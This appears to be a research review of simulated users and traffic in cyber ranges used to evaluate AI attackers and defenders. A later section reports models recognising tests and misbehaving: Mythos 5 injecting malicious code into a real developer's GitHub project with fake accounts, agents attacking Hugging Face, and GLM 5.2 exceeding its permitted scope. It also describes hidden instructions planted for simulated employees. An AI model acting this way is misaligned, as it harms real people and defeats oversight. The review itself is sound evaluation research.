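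Five security experts rated samples of the resulting logs for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The logs averaged 4.20, compared with 4.25 for TWOS, a dataset recorded from student teams in a competition, and 1.78 for CERT, an older synthetic dataset whose emails are mostly meaningless strings of words. TWOS is a modest standard for office realism, since the students were active around the clock and many details in the published messages are masked. The experts also judged only log entries, not the machines. Each simulated employee worked in a container, so an intruder would find no Windows sessions to exploit, as with Droids.

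When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 the same prompts, the simulated office changed considerably with the model. The employees run by GPT-4o communicated seven to eight times as much as the others. Those run by DeepSeek stopped work at 22:47 on average, three hours later than GPT-4o's, because some of them kept revising documents without agreeing that they were finished. With Gemini, 22.5% of simple tasks failed at the first attempt, mostly through wrong use of tools, including calls to tools that didn't exist. All three models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But on a Windows range, three unplanned extra hours at work could give an intruder three more hours to steal the user's credentials.

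Other researchers guide the model with data from real people. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), each model plays the owner of a real mailbox. Its prompt describes how that person writes and tells it to ignore messages that the person would ignore. Without that instruction, a model may answer every message, and two simulated colleagues could keep replying to each other indefinitely. The suggested time for the next mail check comes from a Hawkes process, a statistical model fitted to the owner's past messages. In a Hawkes process, each event makes further events more likely for a while, so messages come in bursts. Santorsola and colleagues' requests don't cluster this way, because each gap between requests is independent of the one before.

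Newsham, Prince and Hyland instead varied personality in *Measuring the Effect of Induced Persona on Agenda Creation in Language-based Agents*. They used prompts based on the five-factor model, a standard description of personality in psychology, and studied how the prompts changed the daily agendas the agents wrote. Their simulated employees are decoys meant to keep real attackers busy while defenders watch.

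GHOSTS now offers some of these functions. *GHOSTS SHADOWS* describes an add-on that connects simulated users to a language model hosted on the builder's own hardware. The add-on can choose a user's next activity and write chat messages, documents and social media posts. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *GHOSTS ANIMATOR Overview*, Animator can also place users in an organisational hierarchy, give them relationships, and update their preferences and beliefs during an exercise. GHOSTS still supports timelines, and some newer simulators, such as the one by Christou and colleagues, still rely on them.

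### Do these models behave like people?

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve language models with human subjects, using 30 tests built from 15 published studies. One test checked whether simulated people, like the real ones, would disclose more about themselves on a casual-looking website than on a formal one. Every model averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models didn't reliably do better.

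Some set-ups scored above 95 on individual behaviour tests when the prompt told the model to reason imperfectly and weigh the loss of privacy against the benefits. These scores are weaker evidence of realism than they appear, because the formula, as published, gives higher scores to stronger reactions even where real people react mildly. It divides the rate of a behaviour in one condition by the rate in the other, and gives 50 points if the two are equal. If 70% of simulated people disclose something on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, the ratio is 1.4 and the score is about 54. A score of 95 requires a ratio of about 63. The behaviour tests are also mostly about privacy and disclosure, so a builder who wants a simulated clerk to fall for fraudulent mail as often as real clerks do would still have to measure that rate separately.

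Research on simulated shoppers suggests that recordings of real users make simulated ones more convincing. In *SIMTRACE*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that models given only a persona complete tasks plausibly but take noticeably different steps from real users. Their system gives the model an anonymised record of a real shopping session to follow, then rejects any action that can't be carried out, departs from the record or seems unlike something a person would do. This method scored best on seven of eight measures of fidelity. Simulating office workers this way would require recordings of employees at work, which few companies would release.

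### Scripted and language-model browsing compared

*Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Song, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the most direct comparisons between simulated and human browsing. Website fingerprinting identifies which site someone is visiting using only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets. The attacker trains a classifier on example traffic from each site. If simulated browsing produces packet patterns similar to those of human browsing, a classifier trained on simulated traffic should also work on human traffic.

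The researchers paid 30 people to browse 20 popular sites for more than 100 hours in total. They also recorded a scripted browser on the same sites and a language-model user on ten of them. For the language-model user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a screenshot and a persona, such as a price-sensitive shopper, and wrote a short instruction like "click the first product". A second agent carried it out in a real browser. The system kept the prompts that led to successful, quick and varied actions, but did not select them for similarity to human behavior.

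| Training traffic | Test traffic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted, 20 sites | Scripted | Up to 99% |
| Scripted, 20 sites | Human | About 10% or less (guessing gives 5%) |
| Human, 5 sites | A person not in the training data | 50% and 54% for two classifiers |
| Human and language model, 5 sites | A person not in the training data | 85% and 77% for the same two |
| Language model only, 1,000 samples per site | Human | 60% and 52% for two classifiers |

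Song and colleagues write in their summary that language-model traffic raises classifier accuracy "into the 80% range", a figure that comes from training on human and language-model traffic together. Classifiers trained on language-model traffic alone usually did worse, though still far better than those trained on scripted traffic, most of which scored 17% or below even with 8,000 samples per site.

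The result is good evidence that the language-model user produced more human-like packet patterns than this particular script. It is weaker evidence against scripts in general, because the paper describes the scripted browser inconsistently. In one passage, the browser chooses products, plays videos and pauses at random; in another, it only loads pages and moves on after a fixed time, without scrolling. If the second description is right, much of the difference may come from scrolling and clicking, which a GHOSTS timeline or K0ALA could also do.

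The study also assigned the websites to visit, so it didn't test whether a simulated employee would visit plausible sites at plausible times. It didn't cover cookies, saved passwords or documents, which matter more to an intruder on a workstation than the spacing of encrypted packets does. The packet patterns would matter mainly to an agent that monitors the network or to a defender's detector.

### Years of work that never happened

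Even a convincing simulated user who starts on Monday leaves only a few days of material by the end of the week, whereas a real office has years of it. Dey and colleagues point out that missing cookies, browsing history or files in the recycle bin can show that nobody has used a machine, and that a lack of mail and documents is a strong sign of this to an attacker.

The safest way to create this material is to settle the facts before generating any text. *SentinelBench* (2026) is a set of ten simulated websites and applications for testing AI agents on long monitoring tasks. Language models write the content for all ten from a shared list of 100 fictional people and 201 other entities, such as companies, so a person who appears in the email program has the same employer on the professional networking site.

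For a range, the list must also include dates and machines. Suppose an accountant called Marta joined in 2021, moved the payroll files to a new server in March 2024, and left that June. The builder's software uses a language model to write her messages to colleagues during the move, dates them to March, and imports them into each participant's mailbox. It puts the old payroll spreadsheets on the shared drive, with Marta as their author and suitable modification dates. Her browser history includes visits to the server manufacturer's support pages. Her account is left in the directory, disabled but still in the payroll group, as former employees' accounts often are.

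Account creation dates in Active Directory can reveal that the users are fabricated. The system records these dates automatically, and an administrator can't simply edit them. If the builder creates all the accounts the day before the test, Marta will have three years of mail and a one-day-old account. An AI agent can find this with a single command, since listing accounts with their dates is ordinary reconnaissance, and it may conclude that it is in a test. The agent also can't pick out accounts whose passwords haven't changed for years, which intruders often look for, because every password is a day old. To avoid both problems, the builder can set the isolated domain's clocks back to 2021 and move them forward as simulated employees join, change passwords and leave.

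Generated text also creates false leads. A model asked for a realistic email about a server migration may invent a server called FS03 and a temporary password. Neither exists on the network, and an attacking agent could use thousands of tokens trying them. Real offices have obsolete passwords too, but the range's builder should know how many the generated files contain. A program can extract every machine name, account and password from those files and compare them with the actual network before the test begins.

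### Traffic records without traffic

Some similarly described research produces only data about activity. In *Knowledge-to-Data*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) used four language models to generate tables of Wi-Fi traffic for training intrusion detectors. Each table has a million rows, 97% of them labelled normal, and 16 features, such as signal strength and frame length. Detectors trained on these tables reached an F1 score of up to 0.956 on real traffic.

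The models received rules and statistics that the researchers had derived from a sample of 100,000 real rows, but not the original recordings. To show that the models had no other access to the data, the paper quotes ChatGPT's statement that it had never seen the dataset. This is poor evidence because a language model can't reliably report what was in its training data.

This method may be useful to someone building a detector, but it can't populate a range. No computer sends the Wi-Fi frames that the rows describe, no server responds, and no one logs in, so an intruder on the network sees nothing. Turning the rows into packets would be another form of replay, with the same problems as recorded traffic.

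### Cost, repeatability and planted instructions

Song and colleagues put the cost of a gigabyte of browsing traffic at about $35 with human participants and $10 with language models. Scripts cost almost nothing to run, so the difference in cost between scripts and language models grows with the number of simulated users. At the pace of the two-week GHOSTS exercise, one operation per user every 75 seconds, a hundred users would need 38,400 decisions in an eight-hour day. If each decision involved reading 3,000 tokens of persona, memory and screen content, the models would read about 115 million tokens that day, more than the 100 million that AISI allowed its attacking agent for a whole attempt.

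Language models also make runs harder to repeat. The same prompt can produce a different action each time, and a company that offers a model over the internet may change or withdraw it between two tests. A model on the builder's own hardware, as in GHOSTS SHADOWS, stays the same and doesn't require a connection out of the range. The builder can also have a model write all the schedules and documents beforehand and use ordinary software to carry out the schedules, much as D2U does with its configuration files. Every attacking agent then faces the same schedules and documents, but the schedules can't respond to the attacker.

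Live responses bring a further risk, because a language model may treat text it reads as an instruction. Yu and colleagues note that even their harmless simulated employees may act on fraudulent mail or misleading messages from colleagues. Some of this is realistic, since a clerk may well send a file to someone who writes from the manager's account. But an intruder could also hide a command in a document, where a person would probably never notice it, and a simulated clerk with access to a terminal might run it. The intruder would then gain control of a machine through a weakness of the simulation, and the test would overstate what the attack could do to a real company. A model trained to be suspicious of such requests could cause the opposite error by refusing to act on mail that would fool many employees.

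A model that controls the workstation from outside still reads whatever appears on the screen, so planted text can still influence it. If the model runs on a computer with other tools or an internet connection, the text could lead it to misuse those too. Yu and colleagues limit each simulated employee's access by role. A builder can go further by giving the model no terminal and letting it choose only from things an office worker would do, such as replying, opening an attachment or calling the help desk. Before the real test, the builder can plant a few hidden instructions and count how many simulated users follow them.

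## How can one tell whether simulated activity is realistic?

Simulated activity can be realistic enough for one purpose but not for another, so a claim that it is realistic should state the measure and the purpose. The traffic from Droids was realistic enough to train an intrusion detector, which reads network records and needs connections of plausible size and timing. It was useless to an intruder looking for Windows sessions, because an attacker looking for credentials needs users who have logged in.

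### Three tests

Researchers can compare statistics of simulated and real activity, train a classifier to tell the two apart, or run the same experiment on both and see whether the results agree.

The easiest method is to compare statistics. The builder measures some property, such as the gaps between a user's connections, in both real and simulated activity. Comparing averages isn't enough, because a program that opens one connection every minute has the same hourly average as a person who opens sixty in five minutes and none for the rest of the hour. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares whole distributions. For every gap length, the builder calculates what share of real gaps are that long or shorter, and does the same for simulated gaps. The distance is the largest difference between the two shares. If 80% of real gaps last ten seconds or less, but only 30% of simulated ones do, the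 distance is at least 0.5.

A simulation can match every property of real activity and still get the combinations wrong. It might have the right number of logins and sent messages, but with half the messages leaving the machine while nobody is logged in. A classifier can find such combinations. The researcher trains it on examples labelled as real or simulated, then tests it on new ones. If half of the new examples are simulated, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. High accuracy means that something differs, though the difference may be harmless, like a browser version. Low accuracy means only that this classifier found no difference in the data it had. For example, a classifier given only connection logs can't detect that a workstation's memory contains no credentials.

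The most direct test is to run the same experiment on simulated and real activity. If an AI agent succeeds equally often in both, and by the same route, the remaining differences don't matter for that experiment. But few companies would let an AI agent attack their working network, so researchers usually compare one artificial environment with a more realistic one. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) trained automated defenders in a simplified simulator and then tested them on a range of 37 virtual machines with simulated users. On the range, a rule-based defender blocked the attacker, but its overall cost was high because it shut down or isolated machines in response to every alert. Five people with experience in reading logs handled false alarms better and had the lowest overall cost. Without simulated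 users, the rule-based defender would probably have reacted to fewer false alarms.

### PHASE

*PHASE* (Lamp, Hiser and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier for simulated users at the University of Virginia. Its input comes from Zeek, a program that monitors a copy of the network's traffic and writes one record per connection. Each record gives the ports, protocol, duration, amount of data sent in each direction and how the connection ended, but not what anyone wrote or read.

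Training the classifier required traffic from known sources, so a panel of five, including network administrators and faculty members, labelled the devices on an academic network using its address assignments and name-server records. Desktops and laptops counted as human, and printers, thermostats, servers and experimental virtual machines as non-human. The panel left out phones because their addresses change. The researchers collected data in three terms between June 2024 and May 2025, each with 50 to 117 human devices and 229 to 258 non-human ones.

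PHASE divides each device's day into 1,440 minutes. For each minute, it averages quantities such as byte counts and keeps the most frequent value of categories such as the protocol. A neural network looks for short patterns across neighbouring minutes and longer ones across the whole day, which it processes forwards and backwards. It produces a score between 0.01 and 0.99, with scores above 0.5 meaning the day looks human. The network never receives the devices' addresses, so it can't memorise them.

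PHASE's accuracy was 93.9% in the autumn, 97.0% in the summer and 95.4% in the spring. Most devices were non-human, and in the summer a classifier that labelled every device non-human would have been about 82% accurate. Lamp and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, which was between 93.8% and 98.0%. In the summer, about one in five of the days that PHASE classed as human came from a non-human device.

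These figures measure how well PHASE distinguishes desktops and laptops from printers and servers. The training data contained no simulated users. PHASE may also have learned to recognise individual devices if data from the same laptop on different days appeared in both the training and test sets. The split kept the proportion of human devices constant, which doesn't prevent this overlap.

Lamp and colleagues then scored simulated users from the Human plugin for Caldera, MITRE's software for automating attacks. The users ran on 14 Linux virtual machines with the plugin's default persona, which browses the web and types simple commands at random intervals. They averaged 0.24 with the summer model and 0.31 with the autumn model, well below the threshold for human activity.

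To find out why, the researchers used SHAP, a method based on game theory that measures how much each input contributes to a model's output. At 15:31, for example, the model associated many connections and packets with people, while the simulated users were exchanging very little data. Across the whole day, the most influential features were how connections ended, the sequence of packets within them, and the number of bytes that the monitoring equipment failed to capture. Missed bytes can depend on the equipment and the device's place in the network as well as on the user. The model was also sensitive to activity in the hours after midnight. The researchers suspect that computers install updates then, so a device may look human partly because of activity that is automatic.

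In a revised persona, the simulated users did the same tasks but stopped for an hour after a random number of them, as if for a break or a meeting. Their scores rose with all three models. This is useful to builders because changing a single setting made the traffic look more like that of the campus's real users. But the diagnosis doesn't clearly explain the improvement, since the fault at 15:31 was too little traffic and the revision added idle time. The same models were also used to guide and evaluate the change, so the higher scores don't show that a different classifier would rate the users as more realistic.

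The machines that the simulated users ran on may also have lowered the scores. They were virtual machines in a server cluster, and PHASE had learned to classify such machines as non-human. Having a person browse from one of the 14 machines for a day would have shown how much the machine affected the score, but Lamp and colleagues report no such comparison.

All of the real traffic came from one academic network, where activity picked up at about ten in the morning. The study is therefore evidence only that the default persona's traffic didn't resemble that of the desktops and laptops on that campus. A bank or factory would need its own recordings and its own model, because a simulated accountant who starts at eight and works on a file server all day might score badly against the campus data and still resemble a real accountant. Lamp and colleagues propose collecting data in other time zones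 and cultures.

### The DARPA tests of 1998 and 1999

The best-known case of misleading background traffic comes from Lincoln Laboratory, which tested intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, the laboratory first considered recording a working network. That would have exposed private information, which proved impractical to remove completely, and attacking the network could have damaged it. The laboratory instead built an isolated network that imitated a small Air Force base and its connection to the internet.

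Programs on this network simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers. A simulated programmer mostly edited and compiled code, sent mail and read manual pages, with the timing and frequency of these actions taken from a statistical profile. Some emails came from public mailing lists, and a program generated others using the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real messages. Modified operating systems made a few computers appear to be thousands. People did tasks too complex to automate, such as upgrading software.

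*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues) reports that the test's traffic resembled measurements from one small Air Force base in volume, mix of services and variation over the day. The test included more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The data filled a gap, and more than 90 sites had already downloaded the 1998 version.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that matching these statistics didn't validate the test. The laboratory ranked detectors partly by their false alarms, which come from the background traffic, but it had published no evidence that real traffic would cause similar ones. Real networks also carry "crud", such as malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, and McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included it. On four days that he checked, the data rate was between 9 and 51 kilobits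 per second, compared with about 500 for a university building with around 100 workstations. The attacks were also unevenly distributed. In the 1998 test phase, 45 were aimed at one machine, and a developer who noticed this could have reduced false alarms by ignoring most of the network.

McHugh argued that the laboratory had to show, for example with a pilot study, that these faults hadn't changed the results, though he didn't claim that they had.

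Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that test results could depend on faults in the simulated traffic. They wrote a detector that they thought couldn't possibly work. It read a single byte from the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had never occurred in the training data. When it read the third byte of the sender's address, it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official test had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

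The trick worked because the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so an attacker's address was usually new. Traffic that Mahoney and Chan collected from a university server had 24,924. When they mixed this traffic into the simulation, the same detector found none of the attacks. Other features of the simulation were also artificial. Every packet that opened a connection carried four bytes of options. In the real traffic, the first four option bytes alone took 103 different values. Some simulated attacks also had unusual values in a counter that falls by one each time a packet passes through a router, probably because the attacks and the background traffic came from different physical machines.

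Mahoney and Chan then tested five serious detectors, including four they had developed. They counted a detection as legitimate if the feature that triggered it was related to the attack. For example, an unfamiliar address is a legitimate sign of an attack that fakes its address, but not of an attack on a public web server, where unfamiliar visitors are normal.

| Detector | Attacks detected in simulated traffic (legitimate) | Attacks detected in mixed traffic (legitimate) |
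|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 (2) | 1 (1) |
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |

The five detectors lost between 55% and 83% of their detections, but their ranking stayed the same. An artificial background can thus greatly inflate results while preserving the ranking. Such results would be adequate for choosing the best of the five, but not for deciding how far to rely on any of them. The same distinction applies to AI attackers, because deciding whether a model is safe to release requires knowing how capable it is, not only whether it beats the previous model.

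Mahoney and Chan had one source of real traffic, recorded about three years after the simulation, and it contained some attacks of its own. Mixing it into the simulated traffic also removed many legitimate detections, so part of the decline in detections came from the task becoming harder. These limits cast more doubt on the size of the correction than on the existence of the problem, since one byte of an address shouldn't reveal almost half of all attacks in any realistic network. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, still described the simulated data as widely used and found another artefact, its extreme variation over time.

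### When background is worse than none

A detector test without background traffic obviously can't measure false alarms. Tests on the DARPA data gave precise false-alarm rates that looked like measurements of a working network. Unrealistic background traffic can therefore mislead people more than none at all, because they have less reason to doubt the results.

The same could happen with an AI attacker. Suppose a builder adds 400 employee accounts to a quiet range that had five. A script creates them all in the same format with no description, but the account that leads to the database, which the designer made by hand, has a description and an unusual name. An agent that lists the accounts will notice it immediately. A tester who would have known that finding it was easy on the quiet range might now credit the agent with picking the right account out of hundreds.

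A builder can test for this fault with a program as crude as Mahoney and Chan's. If a rule that checks only the length of an account's description can find everything the designer planted, the simulated background activity doesn't conceal any of it.

Simulated users that operate real applications avoid some artefacts. Mahoney and Chan exempted the DARPA audit logs from their criticism because real operating systems and software had produced them. But the timing of the activity can still be unrealistic, as when forty simulated clerks open Excel in the same second, even though each log entry is genuine.

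### Can an AI agent recognise a range as a test?

Artefacts could also show the attacker that the network is a range. On a quiet range, a query to the directory can show that nobody has ever logged in. Some malware already checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment and behaves harmlessly if it is. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares this with the testing of AI agents, but leaves open whether agents can reason about their test environment in a similar way. An empty network doesn't prove that the attacker is in a test, since a company's backup site may look much the same.

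The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between how often a model mentions being tested without being asked and how well it can tell records of tests from records of real use when asked. The study also distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. An agent ordered to steal a protected database may suspect a test before it sees any machines, and simulated employees wouldn't change that.

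In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces aspects of the incident with other models, OpenAI's agents had recognised that they were in ExploitGym, a well-known public test. They could recognise it from what they knew about the test, whether or not the network had users. In the reproduction, agents often said their task was a test or artificial.

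Such statements don't prove that a model can tell a test from real use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, note that some models say they are in a simulation even when they aren't. Their study at AISI examines one of 122 runs, which covered seven models and two ranges. In that run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real developer's project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake accounts to press for its approval. It called the people it was targeting "personas". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had concluded that GitHub was probably real, but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

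Background traffic can encourage this mistake. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked models whether the developer was real, the strongest evidence given in one answer was that a machine on the range contacted GitHub every minute or two, as many programmers' computers do. In another answer, a model pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project and argued that exercise designers plant such files to show the intended route. Looking for planted clues is a good strategy on a quiet range, where designers have planted everything useful, so an agent that relies on it could do better there than in a company where nobody has left any.

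### Suspicion and changed behaviour

An agent that says it is in a test might have acted the same way without that belief. To check whether the belief affected Mythos 5's behavior, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work, indicating that the developer was a real person and the internet connection was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

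When the researchers added about four pieces of evidence that the developer was real, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm real people and was outside the scope of the test. Even with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the Hugging Face reproduction, a model called GLM 5.2 decided that its capabilities were being tested and then tried methods outside the permitted scope. Suspicion can therefore make an agent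 more or less cautious, depending on what it thinks the test is for. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* concludes that awareness of being tested probably affected its results but wasn't the main cause of the behaviour.

A weakness of the AISI experiments is that the developer in these follow-up runs really was simulated, since another AI system with no internet access produced the replies to the agent's commands. A model that said it was simulated was therefore right, even if its reasons were poor. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

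Evidence from outside cybersecurity is mixed as well. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. This may be because the most obviously dangerous tasks cause both suspicion and refusal. *SayDo* finds no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, but then carried out the dangerous instruction.

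There is little evidence that an empty network itself changes an agent's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues varied what the agent knew about the people it was attacking, but not the number of users on the range. Their results do give testers a reason not to dismiss an attack just because the agent called its target simulated, since Mythos 5 also called real people simulated.

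## Do the ranges used to test AI agents contain simulated users?

Researchers who test AI attackers describe the machines, vulnerabilities and defences of their ranges in some detail but seldom mention simulated users. These appear mainly in commercial products and in ranges for AI defenders, such as the 37-machine range on which Nyberg and colleagues tested automated incident response.

Many tests of AI hacking don't simulate an office. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark with six earlier ones. Three of the six have no workplace to fill with simulated users, because they set puzzles or ask the agent to reproduce or exploit single vulnerabilities. The comparison rates realism by whether the environment is real and whether it includes zero-days, which are vulnerabilities nobody has made public, but not by whether it includes user activity.

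### The Last Ones

AISI compares models using a 32-step attack on a corporate network, run on a range called The Last Ones. The attack starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

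AISI judged that the lack of defenders, defensive tools and penalties for alerts made its ranges easier targets than real networks. It did not mention users or background traffic, whose absence could also make a range harder.

In the same post, AISI said it planned to equip later ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response, but it did not mention simulated employees.

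### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December 2026, has no weak route planted for the model to find, unlike The Last Ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a way through a company network with a reviewed security design. Designing, building and securing the range took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

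The fullest press account, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research networks each have their own Active Directory forest, an independent directory with its own administrators. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no credentials for it, and had to recover the password hash of the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. Windows creates that account with every domain, so it would exist even if the range had no simulated users.

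OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to a single run of 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the range, and so reach protected services and domain controllers without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the test therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". Mathur also calls the simulated network weakly defended, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s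 Offensive Capabilities* shows that AISI used that description for The Last Ones.

Help Net Security lists "no real users and no legacy clutter" among the ways in which Zero Energy differs from most organisations' networks. The lack of legacy clutter means that the range was missing at least some of what past use leaves behind, such as forgotten accounts and outdated systems. It could still have had simulated users, such as GHOSTS clients. AISI's abstract doesn't mention user activity, and the press accounts leave open whether scripted users ran.

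AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates the credentials of logged-in users from the rest of the machine, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. If no simulated users logged in during the test, this probably helped the attacker less than it would in an office, because Credential Guard would have had few credentials to protect.

During a 42.6-hour run, a real company's staff would arrive and leave about twice, and some would change passwords or restart their machines. If the range had no simulated users, GPT-6 Astra could return to a machine after a day and a half and find it largely unchanged.

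The models got in through technical research, drawing on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals, and they built or repaired their own tools. None of this depends on an employee making a mistake. Zero Energy was therefore probably harder to attack than a real network in that it offered few careless mistakes to exploit, but easier in that it had no security team or incident response. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the design, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

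Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside, but neither change concerns simulated users.

### AgentCyberRange

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University published AgentCyberRange in June 2026, and it is open to other researchers. Half of it tests attacks on web applications. The other half consists of eight networks with 156 internal machines. In these networks, the agent receives the address of an entry point and has to take over as much as it can within 500 steps and two hours.

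Only 43 of the 156 machines belong to a route of attack. The other 113, or 72%, are decoys, most of them running services with no exploitable weakness. The clutter in these networks therefore consists of extra machines rather than traces left by people. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on decoys, whereas an experienced tester would have first ranked the targets by likely value.

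The state of the range also changes. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent has to set up access that it can recover after a restart. Some ranges have antivirus software that removes malicious files. In some ranges, an AI agent plays a defender. The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

The design principles call for several network layers, realistic roles for machines, common attack techniques and modern software such as wikis and code repositories, but not for simulated employees. The machines are Docker containers, with the same limits as those in Droids. Liu and colleagues state that they do not test phishing, other social engineering or attacks on Windows domains, and these exclusions rule out much of what simulated employees would contribute.

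OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks on internal networks. When Liu and colleagues told the agents the network's layout and specific weaknesses, the best result rose to 46.3%.

In one network, the agent was supposed to break into a Confluence wiki, find credentials there for the company's code repository, read the source code of a file-sharing application and exploit a flaw in it. Agents broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically for credentials and internal knowledge, so they never found the rest of the route. A separate agent built for penetration testing failed in the same way. The test would have missed this weakness if the wiki had no stored content. Searching a wiki as large as a real company's would have been harder, but Liu and colleagues don't compare wikis of different sizes.

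### Products for testing AI defenders

Companies that sell ranges do advertise users and traffic. SimSpace's *AI Proving Grounds Playbook* (2026) divides its range into three layers, with infrastructure at the bottom, applications and tools in the middle, and an "activity" layer of agents, users, traffic, application content and attacks on top. The company argues that AI agents fail amid the noise of real security work but rarely in clean laboratory conditions.

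Its competitor Cloud Range launched an AI Validation Range in September 2026 with "complex traffic generation", according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026). Both descriptions are marketing, and neither includes measurements of fidelity. Both products are mainly for organisations testing whether an AI agent can help defend them, so the ranges need ordinary activity for the same reason as earlier ranges for defenders.

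In the table, "not stated" means that the accounts named above do not mention a feature. The range may still have it.

| Range | Builder and date | Machines | Simulated users | Background traffic | Changing state | Active defence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | AISI, results April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None; no penalty for alerts | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
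| Cooling Tower (industrial control systems) | AISI, results April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None; no penalty for alerts | Mythos Preview did not finish |
| Zero Energy | AISI with the security firm SpecterOps, December 2026 | Not stated; "small" | No real users; scripted users not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Automated protection on machines; no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |
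| AgentCyberRange | Liu and colleagues, June 2026 | 156 in eight networks | Not stated | Not stated | Some machines restart periodically | In some networks: antivirus, honeypots, an AI defender | GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of internal network tasks |
| AI Proving Grounds | SimSpace, July 2026 | Not stated | Yes, according to the maker | Yes, according to the maker | Not stated | The AI under test defends | None given |
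| AI Validation Range | Cloud Range, September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, according to the maker | Not stated | The AI under test defends | None given |

### Why builders leave users out

Neither AISI's April post nor AgentCyberRange's design principles explain why simulated employees were left out, but the way both teams run and score their tests suggests possible reasons.

Repeatability is the most obvious reason to leave simulated users out. Liu and colleagues' software resets each network between runs and gives every agent the same instructions and the same number of steps. Simulated users would add differences between runs that fixed random seeds and timetables can't fully remove.

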